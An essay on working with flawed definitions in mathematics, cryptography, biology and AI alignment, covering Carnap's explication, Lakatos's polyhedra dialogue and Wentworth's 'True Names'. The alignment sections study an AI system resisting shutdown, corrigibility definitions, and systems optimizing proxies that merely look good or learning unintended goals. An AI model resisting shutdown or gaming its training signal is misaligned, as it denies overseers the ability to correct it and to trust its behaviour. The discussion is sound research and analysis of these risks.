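# Working with Definitions Known to Be Wrong in Mathematics, Physics, Computer Science and AI Alignment

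## What it means for a definition to be wrong

A formal definition states the meaning of a term precisely enough that people can prove things about whatever satisfies it. Topologists have one for dimension, computer scientists have one for computation, and cryptographers have several for secrecy. Researchers often build a theory on a definition that they expect to replace (a *provisional definition*), and sometimes they already know of a case where it fails. This happens in mathematics, physics and computer science, and especially in AI alignment theory, where people are still revising the definitions of basic terms. People disagree about whether this is a sensible way to work or whether it produces many theorems about the wrong thing.

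### How a stipulation can fail

Some definitions can't be wrong, because whoever introduces the term decides what it means. If someone stipulates that a "raimex" is a rational, imaginative, experiencing being (an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008)), nobody can object that real raimexes are different. But a philosopher who defines "knowledge" is trying to match the word's existing use, so a bad fit is an objection to the definition. Many definitions in theoretical work fall in between, respecting some central uses of an existing term and stipulating the rest.

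*Definitions and Mathematical Knowledge* (Sereni, 2024) describes how mathematicians usually arrive at a definition. They start from patterns of informal use, write down conditions, check whether these exclude cases they want or include cases they don't, and then adjust them. This process is hard to reconcile with the logician Gottlob Frege's view that mathematics should use only pure stipulations.

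A definition can differ from the ordinary notion without being wrong. Set theorists define the ordered pair ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. This makes x a member of a member of the pair, which is not part of what people ordinarily mean by a pair. The difference doesn't matter because mathematicians need ordered pairs to satisfy only one principle, that two pairs are identical exactly when their first components match and their second components match, and the definition satisfies it. Defining the pair as {x, y} would be wrong because it would violate this principle by making ⟨1, 2⟩ and ⟨2, 1⟩ identical.

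### Carnap's explication

In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the standard account of this kind of defining, which he called *explication*. To explicate a vague idea is to replace it with an exact one that is similar enough and more useful. One first clarifies the vague idea informally, with examples and counterexamples, and then states explicit rules for the new concept. Carnap judged the result by four criteria.

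- Similarity: people can use the new concept in place of the old one in the contexts that matter.
- Exactness: the rules for using it are explicit and leave less room for doubt.
- Fruitfulness: it figures in many general statements, meaning laws for an empirical concept and theorems for a logical one.
- Simplicity: the definition, and the laws that use it, are simple. Carnap treated this mostly as a tie-breaker.

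Carnap's stock example is *fish*. Biologists replaced the everyday concept with a narrower one that he called *piscis*, meaning roughly "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate". This excluded whales, which had been clear cases of fish. Carnap accepted that loss of similarity because the new concept is more fruitful, meaning that it supports more general statements in biology. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, points out that the example fits poorly with Carnap's insistence on exactness, since *piscis* would be the better concept for biologists even if it were just as vague as *fish*. Fruitfulness is also hard to measure because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* notes, nobody has a good way to count general statements when trivial variants of a single law would increase the total indefinitely.

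All four criteria are matters of degree, and Carnap concluded that one can't decide in an exact way whether an explication is right or wrong, only whether it is more satisfactory than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* goes further and denies that any vague idea has a single correct replacement. But a definition is still wrong for its users if it fails at the purpose they have in mind, even if it works well for another. For example, botanists have a concept of *berry* that includes bananas and aubergines but excludes strawberries. It is useless in a kitchen, but that doesn't make it wrong for botany.

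Peter Strawson objected that explication changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap replied that many philosophical problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language, so losing the original problem does no harm. Brun's answer, which is more useful here, is to decide beforehand which departures from the old idea are acceptable for the task. Strawson's objection still has some force when people need the old idea itself. Someone who sends a secret message wants it to stay secret, and a fruitful concept that is only close to secrecy doesn't guarantee that.

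### A worked example: nobody can find the key

In private-key encryption, two people share a secret key. The sender uses it to turn a message into a ciphertext, and the receiver uses it to recover the message. An eavesdropper sees only the ciphertext. Katz and Lindell report in *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* that when they ask students what it means for such a scheme to be secure, the first answer is often that nobody who sees a ciphertext can work out the key from it.

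Suppose two people pick a key at random from 2¹²⁸ possibilities, but their encryption and decryption methods both ignore the key and leave the message unchanged.

The ciphertext was computed without the key, so it contains no information about the key. Even an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power can only guess the key, and will be right one time in 2¹²⁸. The scheme therefore meets the definition about as well as any scheme could, even though the eavesdropper reads every message.

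A student might protest "but that's not what I meant", and Katz and Lindell answer that this is exactly the point. The student meant to protect the message, and the key is only a means to that. Later definitions are about the message instead. Hiding the key is necessary for security, since anyone who finds it can decrypt, but the students took it to be sufficient. A proof that a cipher gives away its key would therefore be just as valuable after the definition was replaced, while users would learn almost nothing from a proof that a cipher is "secure" in this sense.

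### Kinds of fault

The key-recovery definition is too wide because it covers cases that it should exclude. A definition can also be too narrow, as a definition of velocity would be if it left out bodies at rest. Carnap remarked that "too narrow" is a much less serious objection than "too wide". Brun doubts that this holds in general, since the best replacement for a vague idea often covers more than the original did. Carnap's remark seems about right for security, because schemes that leak count as secure under a definition that is too wide. A definition that is too narrow leads people to reject good schemes, and Katz and Lindell say that requiring more strength than necessary loses some efficiency.

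Some definitions are inconsistent. Suppose someone defines "x is G" as "x is greater than y and less than 10" and never says what y is. Then 5 is G if y is 4 but not if y is 6, so adding the definition to ordinary arithmetic yields a contradiction, and in classical logic a contradiction implies everything. Frege's attempt to derive arithmetic from logic rested on an inconsistent principle, Basic Law V, which introduced the extensions of concepts (roughly, sets). Sereni notes that Frege's planned third volume, with the full treatment of the real numbers, never appeared. Much of the arithmetic did survive, because later philosophers found that they could derive it from a different and apparently safe principle about when two collections have the same number. Brun treats consistency as a requirement that no amount of fruitfulness can offset, which is surely right for a finished definition, but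 Frege's case suggests that work done under an inconsistent one needn't all be lost.

Other definitions are consistent, but nothing can satisfy them. *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (Rogaway, 2004) supplies the material for an example. A pseudorandom generator is a function that stretches a short random string of n bits, the seed, into a longer string of N bits that should look random. Suppose we define a good generator as one whose output no program can tell from truly random bits. There are only 2ⁿ seeds, so a program can run the generator on all of them and answer "generator" whenever the string it is given is among the outputs. This program is always right on the generator's output, and on truly random strings it is wrong with probability at most 2ⁿ/2ᴺ. That bound is never more than one half, and it is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ if the generator stretches 100 bits to 200. So no generator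 satisfies the definition, and every theorem about generators that are good in this sense is vacuously true. The definition can be repaired by requiring only that no *feasible* program can tell the difference, since a program that takes 2ⁿ steps is not feasible unless the seed is very short.

From here on, a "wrong definition" is one that is too wide, too narrow, inconsistent or impossible to satisfy. A correct definition can still send research in a poor direction. Rogaway's example is early cryptographers' asymptotic definitions of security, which describe what happens to an attacker's chances as the key length grows without limit. He finds nothing false in these definitions, and says that with a little experience one can extract concrete numbers from the asymptotic proofs. But he complains that the approach drew theorists towards complicated and inefficient constructions and put off practitioners,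 until the two groups were attending separate conferences. He says it worsened the gap between them but did not create it. His account is informed testimony rather than a measurement, and he is a party to the dispute because he promoted the alternative with Mihir Bellare.

### Faults known at the time and faults found later

It makes a large difference whether the people using a definition know what is wrong with it. Block ciphers, for example, scramble data in fixed-length blocks under a secret key. The definition that Rogaway presents lets the attacker obtain the encryption of any blocks it likes, and still requires that the results look like those of a random scrambling. He grants that real attackers usually have much less power than this, which makes the definition too narrow. Cryptographers know this but keep the definition because ciphers such as AES appear to meet it, because it makes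 proofs simple, and because nobody had shown the natural weaker definitions to be effective for designing anything.

Rogaway and Bellare published a definition of security for protocols that hand out temporary keys. It tested whether an attacker could tell a real key from a random one, and it required the attacker to make this test its last move. Soon after publication, Charles Rackoff showed by example that a protocol could satisfy the definition and still be unsafe for certain applications that went on to use the key. Dropping the requirement that the test come last fixed the problem. Rogaway also regretted another choice in the same paper "almost immediately", but a published criticism of that choice was still recent in 2004, so people who write a definition may know of a flaw years before readers can find it in print.

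Some cases are harder to classify. Attackers have recovered keys from smart cards by measuring fluctuations in the cards' power consumption, even though the encryption schemes on them had valid security proofs. Katz and Lindell hold that neither the definition nor the proof was wrong, but that the definition did not match the device. Yet one remedy they suggest is to refine the definition to account for power consumption. It therefore seems fair to call the old definition too wide for protecting messages on a smart card, though nobody could have said so before someone thought of measuring the power.

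Researchers can work around a fault in a definition only if they know about it, because they have to avoid the conclusions it would make unreliable.

### Why alignment theory needs definitions

Alignment theory is mathematical and conceptual work on what it would take for an AI system to pursue what people intend. Many of its results describe how an agent with goals of a certain kind will behave, so they depend on what counts as an agent or a goal. A well-known argument is that a system with almost any goal will resist being switched off, since staying on helps with almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a system may have to balance a whole set of goals, including respect for people's wishes, and that what helps with one goal need not serve the whole set. If "goal" is understood this way, the argument needs further assumptions about what the goals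 are and how much weight each one has.

In AI alignment, a *corrigible* system lets people correct it or shut it down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents corrigibility as a more modest target than writing down all of human morality, but researchers keep changing its definition. Nate Soares and colleagues gave four conditions in 2015, covering deception and the repair of safety measures as well as shutdown. Elliott Thornley's narrower 2024 definition requires the agent to shut down when someone presses a button, to neither prevent nor cause the pressing, and otherwise to pursue its goals competently. Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown because he does not assume it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. *Core Safety Values* keeps that ban as a strict requirement. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025)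 cites another list, by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, which also requires the agent to keep people well enough informed to know when to ask for shutdown and to ensure that shutting down does no harm.

### Three positions and four questions

Theorists who face a definition they distrust have three broad views to choose from.

- Wrong definitions drive theory forward, because people find out what they meant by proving things with a flawed definition and running into its counterexamples.
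- The right definition must come first, since results about the wrong thing fail just when people rely on them (the alignment researcher John Wentworth calls a formulation that holds up under such pressure a True Name).
- Exact definitions should wait until people understand the subject well enough to know what needs to be exact.

Each view has some support in the works above. Rogaway expects first attempts at complex definitions to contain errors, and thinks that if the definition is important people will eventually find them. Katz and Lindell make a precise definition the first step in solving any cryptographic problem. On Carnap's account a concept can stay vague until someone needs more precision. These are mostly statements of policy by people describing their own fields, and they don't settle which policy works. For that one has to look at what happened to particular definitions, and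 ask the same things of each:

1. Who knew of the fault, and when?
2. What exposed it?
3. What survived when people replaced the definition?
4. What did the delay cost?

The answers affect how strong each of the three views is. If people usually find a definition's faults by working with it, that favours going ahead with a flawed one, and if most of the theorems still hold after the definition is replaced, little work is lost by doing so. If the faults come to light only after people have relied on the results, the case for getting the definition right first is much stronger. The fourth question can support either approach, since a field can lose years by building on a wrong definition or by waiting for a right one.

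## The view that wrong definitions drive theory forward

The best-known case for going ahead with a flawed definition is Lakatos's (1963) *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, a dialogue in which invented pupils argue with their teacher about a formula for polyhedra (solids with flat faces, such as cubes and pyramids). The footnotes give the real history. The pupils keep finding solids that don't fit the formula, and they end up with definitions that none of them could have written at the start. Lakatos concluded that informal mathematics grows because people improve their guesses through proof and criticism, and that a proof can be worth having even when the statement it was meant to prove is false. He later made a similar case for physics, using Niels Bohr's model of the atom.

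### Euler's formula and Cauchy's proof

In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed that if a polyhedron has V vertices (corners), E edges and F faces, then

V − E + F = 2.

A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Euler checked prisms, pyramids and other bodies as well. In 1811 Augustin-Louis Cauchy gave the proof that the pupils discuss.

1. Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. This removes one face and leaves V and E alone, so it is enough to show that V − E + F = 1 for the flat network. For the cube, 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
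2. Draw diagonals until every face in the network is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. The cube needs five diagonals, which gives 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
3. Remove the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one vertex and one face. Neither changes the total.
4. A single triangle is left, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

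The removal step needs more care than Cauchy gave it. If you take a triangle from the middle of the network, you lose a face and no edges, so the total drops by one. Working inwards from the boundary can also fail, because a bad order can cut the network in two. The cube still satisfies Euler's formula, so only the argument is at fault. Lakatos called a case like this, which refutes a step of the proof, a *local* counterexample, and one that refutes the theorem itself a *global* counterexample. Hans Reichardt was the first to propose a proof that a suitable order always exists, in 1941.

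### Bodies that break the formula

Adrien-Marie Legendre's definition of 1794 made any solid bounded by flat faces a polyhedron. That lets in bodies for which the formula fails.

| Body | V − E + F | Who reported it | Where Cauchy's proof breaks down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cube with a cubical hollow inside | 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 | Simon Lhuilier, 1812–13 | Stretching: removing one face opens only one of the two surfaces |
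| Picture frame with mitred corners | 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 | Lhuilier, 1812–13 | Stretching: the surface is a ring and won't lie flat |
| Two tetrahedra sharing an edge | 6 − 11 + 8 = 3 | Johann Hessel, 1832 | Stretching: one tetrahedron stays closed |
| Small cube standing on a larger one | 16 − 24 + 11 = 3 | Lhuilier, 1812–13 | Diagonals: one face is a square ring |

The frame has four faces on the front, four on the back, four around the outside and four around the opening. A tetrahedron is a triangular pyramid with 4 vertices, 6 edges and 4 faces. Two tetrahedra joined along an edge share that edge and its two vertices. When the small cube stands on the large one, the small cube's bottom face disappears and the large cube's top face becomes a ring. A diagonal drawn across this ring, from the outer square to the inner one, adds an edge but no face, because the ring stays in one piece.

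### What to do with a counterexample

One pupil, Delta, defends the formula by denying that these bodies are polyhedra, which Lakatos called *monster-barring*. Delta argues that a polyhedron is a surface, so the cube with a hollow is two polyhedra. The joined tetrahedra form a single surface, so he adds that exactly two faces must meet at every edge (four meet at the shared one). The picture frame passes that test, so he needs another clause to exclude it. Real mathematicians proposed all of these definitions. Another pupil suggests that Delta define a polyhedron as a body for which V − E + F = 2, and Richard Baltzer came close to doing so in the 1860s. The formula would then be true by definition, and nobody would learn anything from it. Even with his own clauses, Delta has no reason to think that the formula holds for every body he still counts as a polyhedron, because he chose the clauses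 to exclude counterexamples without examining the proof.

*Exception-barring* means accepting the counterexamples and restricting the theorem. Lhuilier listed cavities, tunnels and ring-shaped faces as the exceptions, and both he and his editor, Joseph Gergonne, thought the list was complete, but they had missed the joined tetrahedra. It is safer to restrict the theorem to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. That theorem is true, but it leaves out many polyhedra that satisfy the formula. A cube with a pyramid on top has 9 vertices, 16 edges and 9 faces, and 9 − 16 + 9 = 2. Pushing the tip of the pyramid down into the cube makes the body non-convex but leaves all three counts unchanged, so the formula still holds.

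Lakatos preferred *lemma-incorporation*, which means finding the lemma (a step of the proof stated as its own claim) that fails for the counterexample and making it a condition of the theorem. The picture frame can't be stretched flat after a face is removed, so the teacher calls a polyhedron *simple* if it can be, and restricts the formula to simple polyhedra. The small cube on the larger one is simple, but its V − E + F is 3. The proof fails for this solid at the step where Cauchy drew diagonals, so the teacher also requires every face to be *simply connected*, meaning that any diagonal cuts it in two. The theorem is now that V − E + F = 2 for every simple polyhedron with simply connected faces.

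Another pupil then produces a cylinder. It has three faces (top, bottom and side), two circular edges and no vertices, so its total is 0 − 2 + 3 = 1. One can remove the bottom and flatten the rest. A body without vertices has no diagonals, so it is vacuously true that every diagonal cuts a face in two. The class has to add the condition that each face has at least one diagonal. Some pupils think the repairs will stop one day, others doubt it, and Lakatos held that mathematicians never reach certainty.

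### Definitions that come from proofs

"Simple" and "simply connected" are *proof-generated definitions*. Someone who only looked at solids would have had no reason to write them down, and they are justified because Cauchy's proof needs them. Another proof can therefore lead to another definition. Gergonne's proof works for polyhedra with a face through which, if it were transparent, you could see the inside of every other face. This is a narrower class than Cauchy's.

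A definition that suits one proof can also be too narrow for the original question. Suppose the picture frame has no mitred joints, so that its front and back are each a single ring-shaped face. It then has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 10 faces. Since 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, it satisfies Euler's formula, although it is not simple and two of its faces are not simply connected.

Late in the dialogue, a pupil called Pi objects to the class's account of this history. Pi says Euler's contemporaries were thinking of convex bodies and a few slightly dented ones, for which the formula was true and the proof was sound. Legendre's definition covered far more than he had in mind, and the critics took it literally. In Pi's view, they refuted a claim nobody had made by widening the concept of a polyhedron (*concept-stretching*) until it covered picture frames. I think Pi is right that the definition was too wide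 for what its users meant. But the wider concept turned out to be more interesting, because it led people to ask how V − E + F depends on holes and tunnels, a question that doesn't arise for convex bodies.

*Justifying Definitions in Mathematics* (Werndl, 2009) takes a shorter example, uniform convergence, from Lakatos. A sequence of functions f₁, f₂, f₃, … converges *pointwise* to f if, at each x, the values fₙ(x) approach f(x). Even if every fₙ is continuous (roughly, its graph has no jumps), f may not be. For example, let fₙ(x) = xⁿ for x from 0 to 1. As n grows, xⁿ shrinks towards 0 when x is below 1 but stays at 1 when x = 1, so the limit has a jump at x = 1.

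An attempted proof shows what is missing. To show that f is continuous at a point a, one compares f(a) with f(x) for x close to a:

|f(x) − f(a)| ≤ |f(x) − fₙ(x)| + |fₙ(x) − fₙ(a)| + |fₙ(a) − f(a)|.

The middle term is small when x is close to a, because fₙ is continuous. The other two are small when n is large, but a single n has to work for every x near a, and pointwise convergence doesn't guarantee that such an n exists. *Uniform* convergence does, because it requires that, for any margin of error, all the functions from some n onwards are within that margin of f at every x. The powers xⁿ don't converge uniformly, because however large n is, xⁿ is greater than ½ for some x just below 1.

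Mathematicians took a while to start working this way. In 1826, Niels Henrik Abel complained about general theorems that had exceptions, and he responded by restricting himself to functions that can be written as power series, which is exception-barring again. Lakatos credits Philipp Seidel with first stating, in 1847, the rule of turning the failed step into a condition. Mathematicians kept using pointwise convergence for problems where the limit need not be continuous.

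### What happened outside the classroom

Lakatos described his dialogue as a "rationally reconstructed" history, and the history in his footnotes is much less tidy. For example, the character Delta first says that a polyhedron is a surface and only later that two faces must meet at each edge. Lakatos's source for the surface definition is Ernest de Jonquières in 1890, but August Möbius had published the rule about edges 25 years earlier.

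Some people knew of the fault before Cauchy's proof. Johannes Kepler had described a star-shaped solid in 1619, and in 1809 Louis Poinsot pointed out that counting its twelve five-pointed stars as faces gives a total of 12 − 30 + 12 = −6. Counting the 60 visible triangles instead gives 32 − 90 + 60 = 2, and Poinsot later adopted that reading. Lhuilier's list came out a year or two after Cauchy's proof, but many mathematicians ignored the exceptions or explained them away. August Crelle's textbook of 1826–27 had a proof for all polyhedra. Jakob Steiner read Lhuilier's list and still concluded that the formula held without exception. Jonquières was defending the formula in 1890.

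Cauchy's proof did not expose the fault either. Lhuilier and Hessel got the idea of a hollow solid from mineral collections, where they saw crystals enclosed in other crystals. J. C. Becker was the first to point out the hidden assumption in the proof, in 1869, some 58 years after Cauchy. Lakatos admits that proof analysis, which his pupils take up in their first lesson, really came "many decades later".

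Lhuilier made progress without it. By 1813 he had guessed the formula

V − E + F = 2(C − T + 1) + P,

where C is the number of cavities, T the number of tunnels and P the number of polygons lying inside other faces. This gives the right totals for the hollow cube (4), the mitred frame (0) and the small cube on the larger one (3). For the joined tetrahedra, which he didn't know about, it gives 2 instead of 3. There are other failures too, for instance when tunnels branch. But it goes a long way beyond Euler, and he got there by collecting exceptions, which Lakatos considered an inferior method. The history therefore supports the general claim, that people learned a great deal by using a definition that let in too much, better than it supports his account of how they learned it.

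Euler's formula still holds for convex polyhedra, and Cauchy's argument, with its conditions spelled out, proves something more general. The main harm from the delay seems to have been duplicated work. Hessel rediscovered most of Lhuilier's results twenty years later, and Poinsot had still not heard of the ring-shaped face in 1858. No one relied on the formula in a way that made an error dangerous.

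Cauchy's proof is also short, so testing the definition with it took little work. Longer proofs can take much more. Proof assistants are programs for constructing proofs that a computer can check in full detail. In *The concept of definition*, Paulson (2025) warns that a formal proof that all widgets are stable is of little use if no widgets exist or if everything is stable, and he wants people to check their definitions at the start of a big proof. Simple tests of this kind don't require proving a theorem. For example, counting the vertices, edges and faces of a picture frame is enough to show that Euler's formula fails for it.

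### Other reasons to choose a definition

Lakatos sometimes wrote as though proof-generated definitions ought to replace all others. Werndl tested that idea on ergodic theory, the study of the long-run behaviour of systems that evolve by a fixed rule. Of the six main definitions of random behaviour in a system that she examined, only one was proof-generated.

The Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy of a system is the greatest average amount of information per step that one can get by repeatedly measuring it. In the 1950s mathematicians suspected that two systems could have the same spectrum, a standard test of equivalence, without being equivalent. Endless tosses of a fair coin and endless rolls of a fair three-sided die have the same spectrum. But equivalent systems must also have the same entropy, and the coin produces 1 bit per step while the die produces log₂ 3, or about 1.58. The two systems are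 therefore not equivalent, which confirms the suspicion. Andrei Kolmogorov introduced entropy into ergodic theory partly to settle this question.

The same definition also has what Werndl calls a *natural-world justification*, because it makes precise an idea that helps people describe the world, in this case how much information a system produces. Strong mixing is an easier example. If dye fills a tenth of a fluid at first, then after enough stirring it will fill about a tenth of any region you look at. In symbols,

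μ(Tⁿ(A) ∩ B) → μ(A)μ(B) as n grows,

where A is the part that had dye in it at the start, Tⁿ(A) is where that part has gone after n steps, B is any region and μ measures a region's share of the whole. Nobody needs a theorem in order to see the point of this definition.

A *condition justification* starts from a property that mathematicians already care about and looks for a definition equivalent to it. In 1932 Eberhard Hopf conjectured that a system running in continuous time is strongly mixing exactly when it is ergodic at every fixed time step. Ergodic means that no part of the system stays separate from the rest, apart from parts of size zero. Hopf couldn't prove the conjecture, so he looked for a weaker property that was equivalent to being ergodic at every time step, and arrived at weak mixing. Weak mixing allows exceptions to the dye condition at a set of times that makes up a vanishing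 share of the total. The conjecture later turned out to be false, so a false conjecture had led him to a good definition, much as in the dialogue, although this definition is justified by the equivalence and not by its use in a proof.

Mathematicians also adopt a definition because it drops a requirement that turned out to be unnecessary, which Werndl calls *redundancy justification*. A Bernoulli system is equivalent to a series of independent trials, such as rolls of a die. For continuous time, the obvious definition requires this equivalence for time steps of every length. Donald Ornstein proved in 1973 that if it holds for steps of length one, it holds for all other lengths, so the shorter definition requires it only for length one.

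Werndl agrees with Lakatos that proof-generated definitions are a better answer to counterexamples than monster-barring or exception-barring. She thinks nearly all modern mathematical subjects have a similar mixture of justifications for their definitions, but she bases this on her general knowledge of mathematics and examined only one field in detail. Her warning against confusing these justifications is more useful. Ornstein chose another definition of a Bernoulli system because it was equivalent to the original and easier to apply. Two philosophers, Robert Batterman and Lawrence Sklar, later explained it as though it expressed an intuitive idea of randomness, but Werndl shows that their explanation also fits systems that are not Bernoulli. If someone chooses a definition to make a proof work, the proof's success is not evidence that the definition captures the idea it is named after.

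### False models in biology

Wimsatt, in *False Models as Means to Truer Theories*, asks what makes some false models helpful and others not, a question that also applies to wrong definitions. He is writing about scientific models, which nearly always simplify or leave something out, and he lists twelve uses for a model known to be false. For example, it can be the first in a series of more realistic models, or a baseline for measuring the effect of whatever it omits. But he emphatically denies that every false model will lead to the truth. He cares most that people can *localise* the errors, that is, trace a failure to a particular part of the model. This is often possible when a model leaves out one relevant cause, but usually not when it gets most of its objects and interactions wrong.

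His main example is the mapping of genes in fruit flies. Genes on the same chromosome tend to pass to offspring together, but paired chromosomes sometimes swap segments (a crossover), which can separate them. In 1913 Alfred Sturtevant used how often two genes were separated as a measure of the distance between them. If gene B lies between A and C, the distance from A to C should equal the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. This worked for genes close together, but for genes far apart the measured distance from A to C was slightly less than the sum.

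The group around Thomas Hunt Morgan, to which Sturtevant belonged, could explain why the crossover percentages for two adjacent intervals add up to more than the percentage for the whole. If one crossover happens between A and B and another between B and C, then A and C end up together again and the observer counts no crossover. Suppose that each interval has a 10% chance of a crossover, independently of the other. Then A and C separate in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of cases, not 20%. Sturtevant saw fewer double crossovers than independence implies, so that assumption was wrong too, and he proposed that one crossover prevents others nearby. He learned from each false assumption by looking at where it failed. After 1934 biologists could see bands on giant chromosomes and locate genes directly. They found that Sturtevant's method had put the genes in the right order, but that distances on his map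 were not proportional to physical distances, a possibility he had warned of from the start.

Cauchy's proof meets the same requirement, since anyone can check its steps against the picture frame and see which one fails. When a definition has neither worked examples nor a proof that depends on its details, people may find out that something is wrong without finding out what.

### Productive mistakes in alignment research

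Shimi (2022), in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, argues for this view in alignment research. He wouldn't bet on any existing proposal but thought the field was making progress anyway. His title comes from the mathematician Goro Shimura's remark that his friend Yutaka Taniyama made many mistakes, mostly in the right direction. Shimi also gives examples from science, such as Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy, which at first predicted observations less accurately than the system it eventually replaced.

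He then gives a doubt and a benefit for each of several research programmes. For instance, he wonders whether a set of theorems about AI systems seeking power leaves out how they would use it, and whether its assumptions match how goals arise in practice. But he says the formal version made such gaps easier to notice. This resembles the argument about polyhedra, because people could see what was missing once someone had written down a definition and derived something from it. He expects most new ideas to be garbage, and recommends trying many different ones and learning from them as fast as possible.

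One commenter agreed that many great ideas had looked like garbage at first, but suspected that many bad ideas had too, and asked whether anyone could have told them apart at the time. This objection applies to Lakatos as well as to Shimi, because historians tend to write about the wrong definitions that proved useful, and few people would read about one that mathematicians studied for years and then forgot. The polyhedra example shows that a wrong definition *can* lead to a better theory, but finding out how often this happens would require counting the failures too, which none of these works tries to do.

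Another reply was that alignment research may be trying to do something impossible. Mathematicians once looked for a general formula for solving fifth-degree equations using only arithmetic and roots, but no such formula exists. The commenter wanted at least a few people to look for a proof that alignment is impossible, and reported that Shimi was open to this. The reply is only a partial objection to Shimi's view, since people who try to solve a problem often find out why they can't.

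The most serious objection in the comments is that alignment researchers have to solve *this particular problem*. Histories of science are full of poor ideas that ended up solving an important problem, but often not the one people had set out to solve. That was fine for polyhedra, where mathematicians could limit their theorem to the solids for which Cauchy's proof worked, because nobody needed it to cover picture frames. Someone trying to prove that an AI system is safe can also change the definition of "safe" until the proof works, but then has to show separately that the new definition still rules out the harms people were worried about.

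## The view that the right definition must come first

A mathematician who learns that a definition of "polyhedron" is too broad can repair it and carry on. In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), John Wentworth argues that alignment research needs to do better than that, because powerful AI systems will put its definitions under much more strain. He says this is why some people who worry about AI study questions like "what is an agent?". They are looking for what he calls *True Names*, mathematical formulations that keep working under strong optimization pressure, where optimizing means searching through many possibilities for the ones that score highest on some measure.

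### From labels to True Names

Wentworth starts with a plan he considers obviously stupid, in which people label plans and outcomes as good or bad and developers train an AI system to pursue the ones labelled good. One problem is that people will label some bad things "good" because they look good, so training favours whatever looks good. The other is that the system may learn a goal that matches the labels during training but not outside it. Similarly, evolution selected humans for having offspring, but humans now use condoms to avoid having them.

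Neither problem is serious at first, since most things that look good to people are good. They become serious because a proxy stops tracking what it stands for once it becomes the target of optimization (*Goodhart's law*). Wentworth tells a story about a Soviet nail factory that made huge numbers of tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded the number of nails. When they rewarded total weight instead, it made heavy lumps of steel.

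The rest of the argument is that powerful AI systems will optimize very hard, and a definition that only roughly captures an idea is a proxy that will fail under that pressure. People therefore need definitions that won't fail. A True Name for human values would deal with the first problem, and so might one for corrigibility or for a "pointer" from which a system could work out what people value. For the second problem, True Names for "optimizer" and "goal" would let people inspect a trained system for goals they hadn't intended. These concepts depend on others, such as abstraction and an agent's model of the world, so the search for True Names soon leads to questions that sound like philosophy.

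Wentworth grants that people sometimes succeed without a definition. Competitive markets and reputations produced decent nails long before economists had a mathematical theory of either. The one-time pad, a cipher that uses a fresh random key as long as the message, seemed obviously secure before anyone could prove it. But people also got markets and encryption wrong many times, often with disastrous results, and they couldn't easily tell which parts of a working system were essential. So the argument shows at most that people without True Names would have trouble knowing whether a system was safe, not that safe AI is impossible without them.

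### The radio leak

Wentworth gives a counterexample to the common view that every measure is an imperfect proxy that eventually fails when optimized (Goodhart's law). A piece of secure electronic equipment gives off a faint radio signal. The designers make sure that this signal has zero correlation with the signals inside the equipment, but an adversary still extracts information from it with more advanced statistics. If the designers had ensured zero *mutual information* instead, no method, however clever, would have helped the adversary.

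The correlation of two quantities X and Y is

corr(X, Y) = (E[XY] − E[X]E[Y]) / (σ_X σ_Y),

where E is the average and σ the standard deviation. It measures how closely the two follow a straight line. Their mutual information is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y)) ],

summed over all pairs of values. This is how many bits, on average, one learns about X from seeing Y.

Suppose the internal signal X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the radio leaks Y = X². Then XY = X³ = X, so X and XY both average 0, and the correlation between X and Y is zero. But an adversary who picks up Y learns whether X is 0. Before listening, the adversary's uncertainty about X is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Afterwards it is zero when Y = 0, which happens a third of the time, and 1 bit when Y = 1, because X could be −1 or 1. That averages 0.67 bits, so the leak carries about 0.92 bits. It also doubles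 the adversary's chance of guessing X correctly, from one third to two thirds.

Mutual information is zero only when X and Y are independent, which means that seeing Y doesn't change the probability of any value of X. The adversary then can't learn anything about X from the recording, because anything they do with it is a calculation on Y, so the designers don't have to consider possible attacks one by one.

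### How to recognise a True Name

Wentworth's "acid test" is to prove, both mathematically and by experiment, that whatever satisfies the definition also has the other properties people expect of the concept. Zero mutual information passes the mathematical part because it implies that listening doesn't improve anyone's guesses. The students' definition of secure encryption fails because a scheme can hide its key perfectly and still reveal every message.

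His main example from physics is force. In reply to a reader, he imagines someone in 1665 measuring force by how far a spring stretches. That person would need a reason to trust the spring in untested situations. The law force = mass × acceleration provides one, because measurements of all three quantities keep agreeing with it. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, he says researchers have to work out such concepts more or less together, and he expects the same of intelligence, agency, optimization and world models.

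In the interview, Wentworth also discusses theorems built on a wrong definition, using modularity as an example. A system is modular if it divides into parts and most interactions happen within a part rather than between parts. People who study modularity in neural networks usually measure it with what Wentworth calls a hacky notion from graph theory. He expects theorems about such a notion to require a lot of assumptions and prove little, because some modular systems won't meet the definition and some systems that meet it won't be modular in the way that matters.

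Wentworth's own research is closer to Lakatos's account than his conclusion suggests. He had been using theorems which seem to show that if nobody can extract a sure profit from a trader, the trader must be maximizing the expected value of some *utility function*, a numerical score for outcomes. But nobody can extract a sure profit from an ideal financial market, yet it need not have a utility function. Suppose the traders in a market together hold 150 Apple shares and 150 Google shares. They might swap them one for one or two for one, depending on how earlier trades distributed wealth among them. The theorems relied on an unstated assumption that preferences don't depend on history. Wentworth looked for the assumption that failed and revised the theorems, as Lakatos's teacher did when faced with the picture frame.

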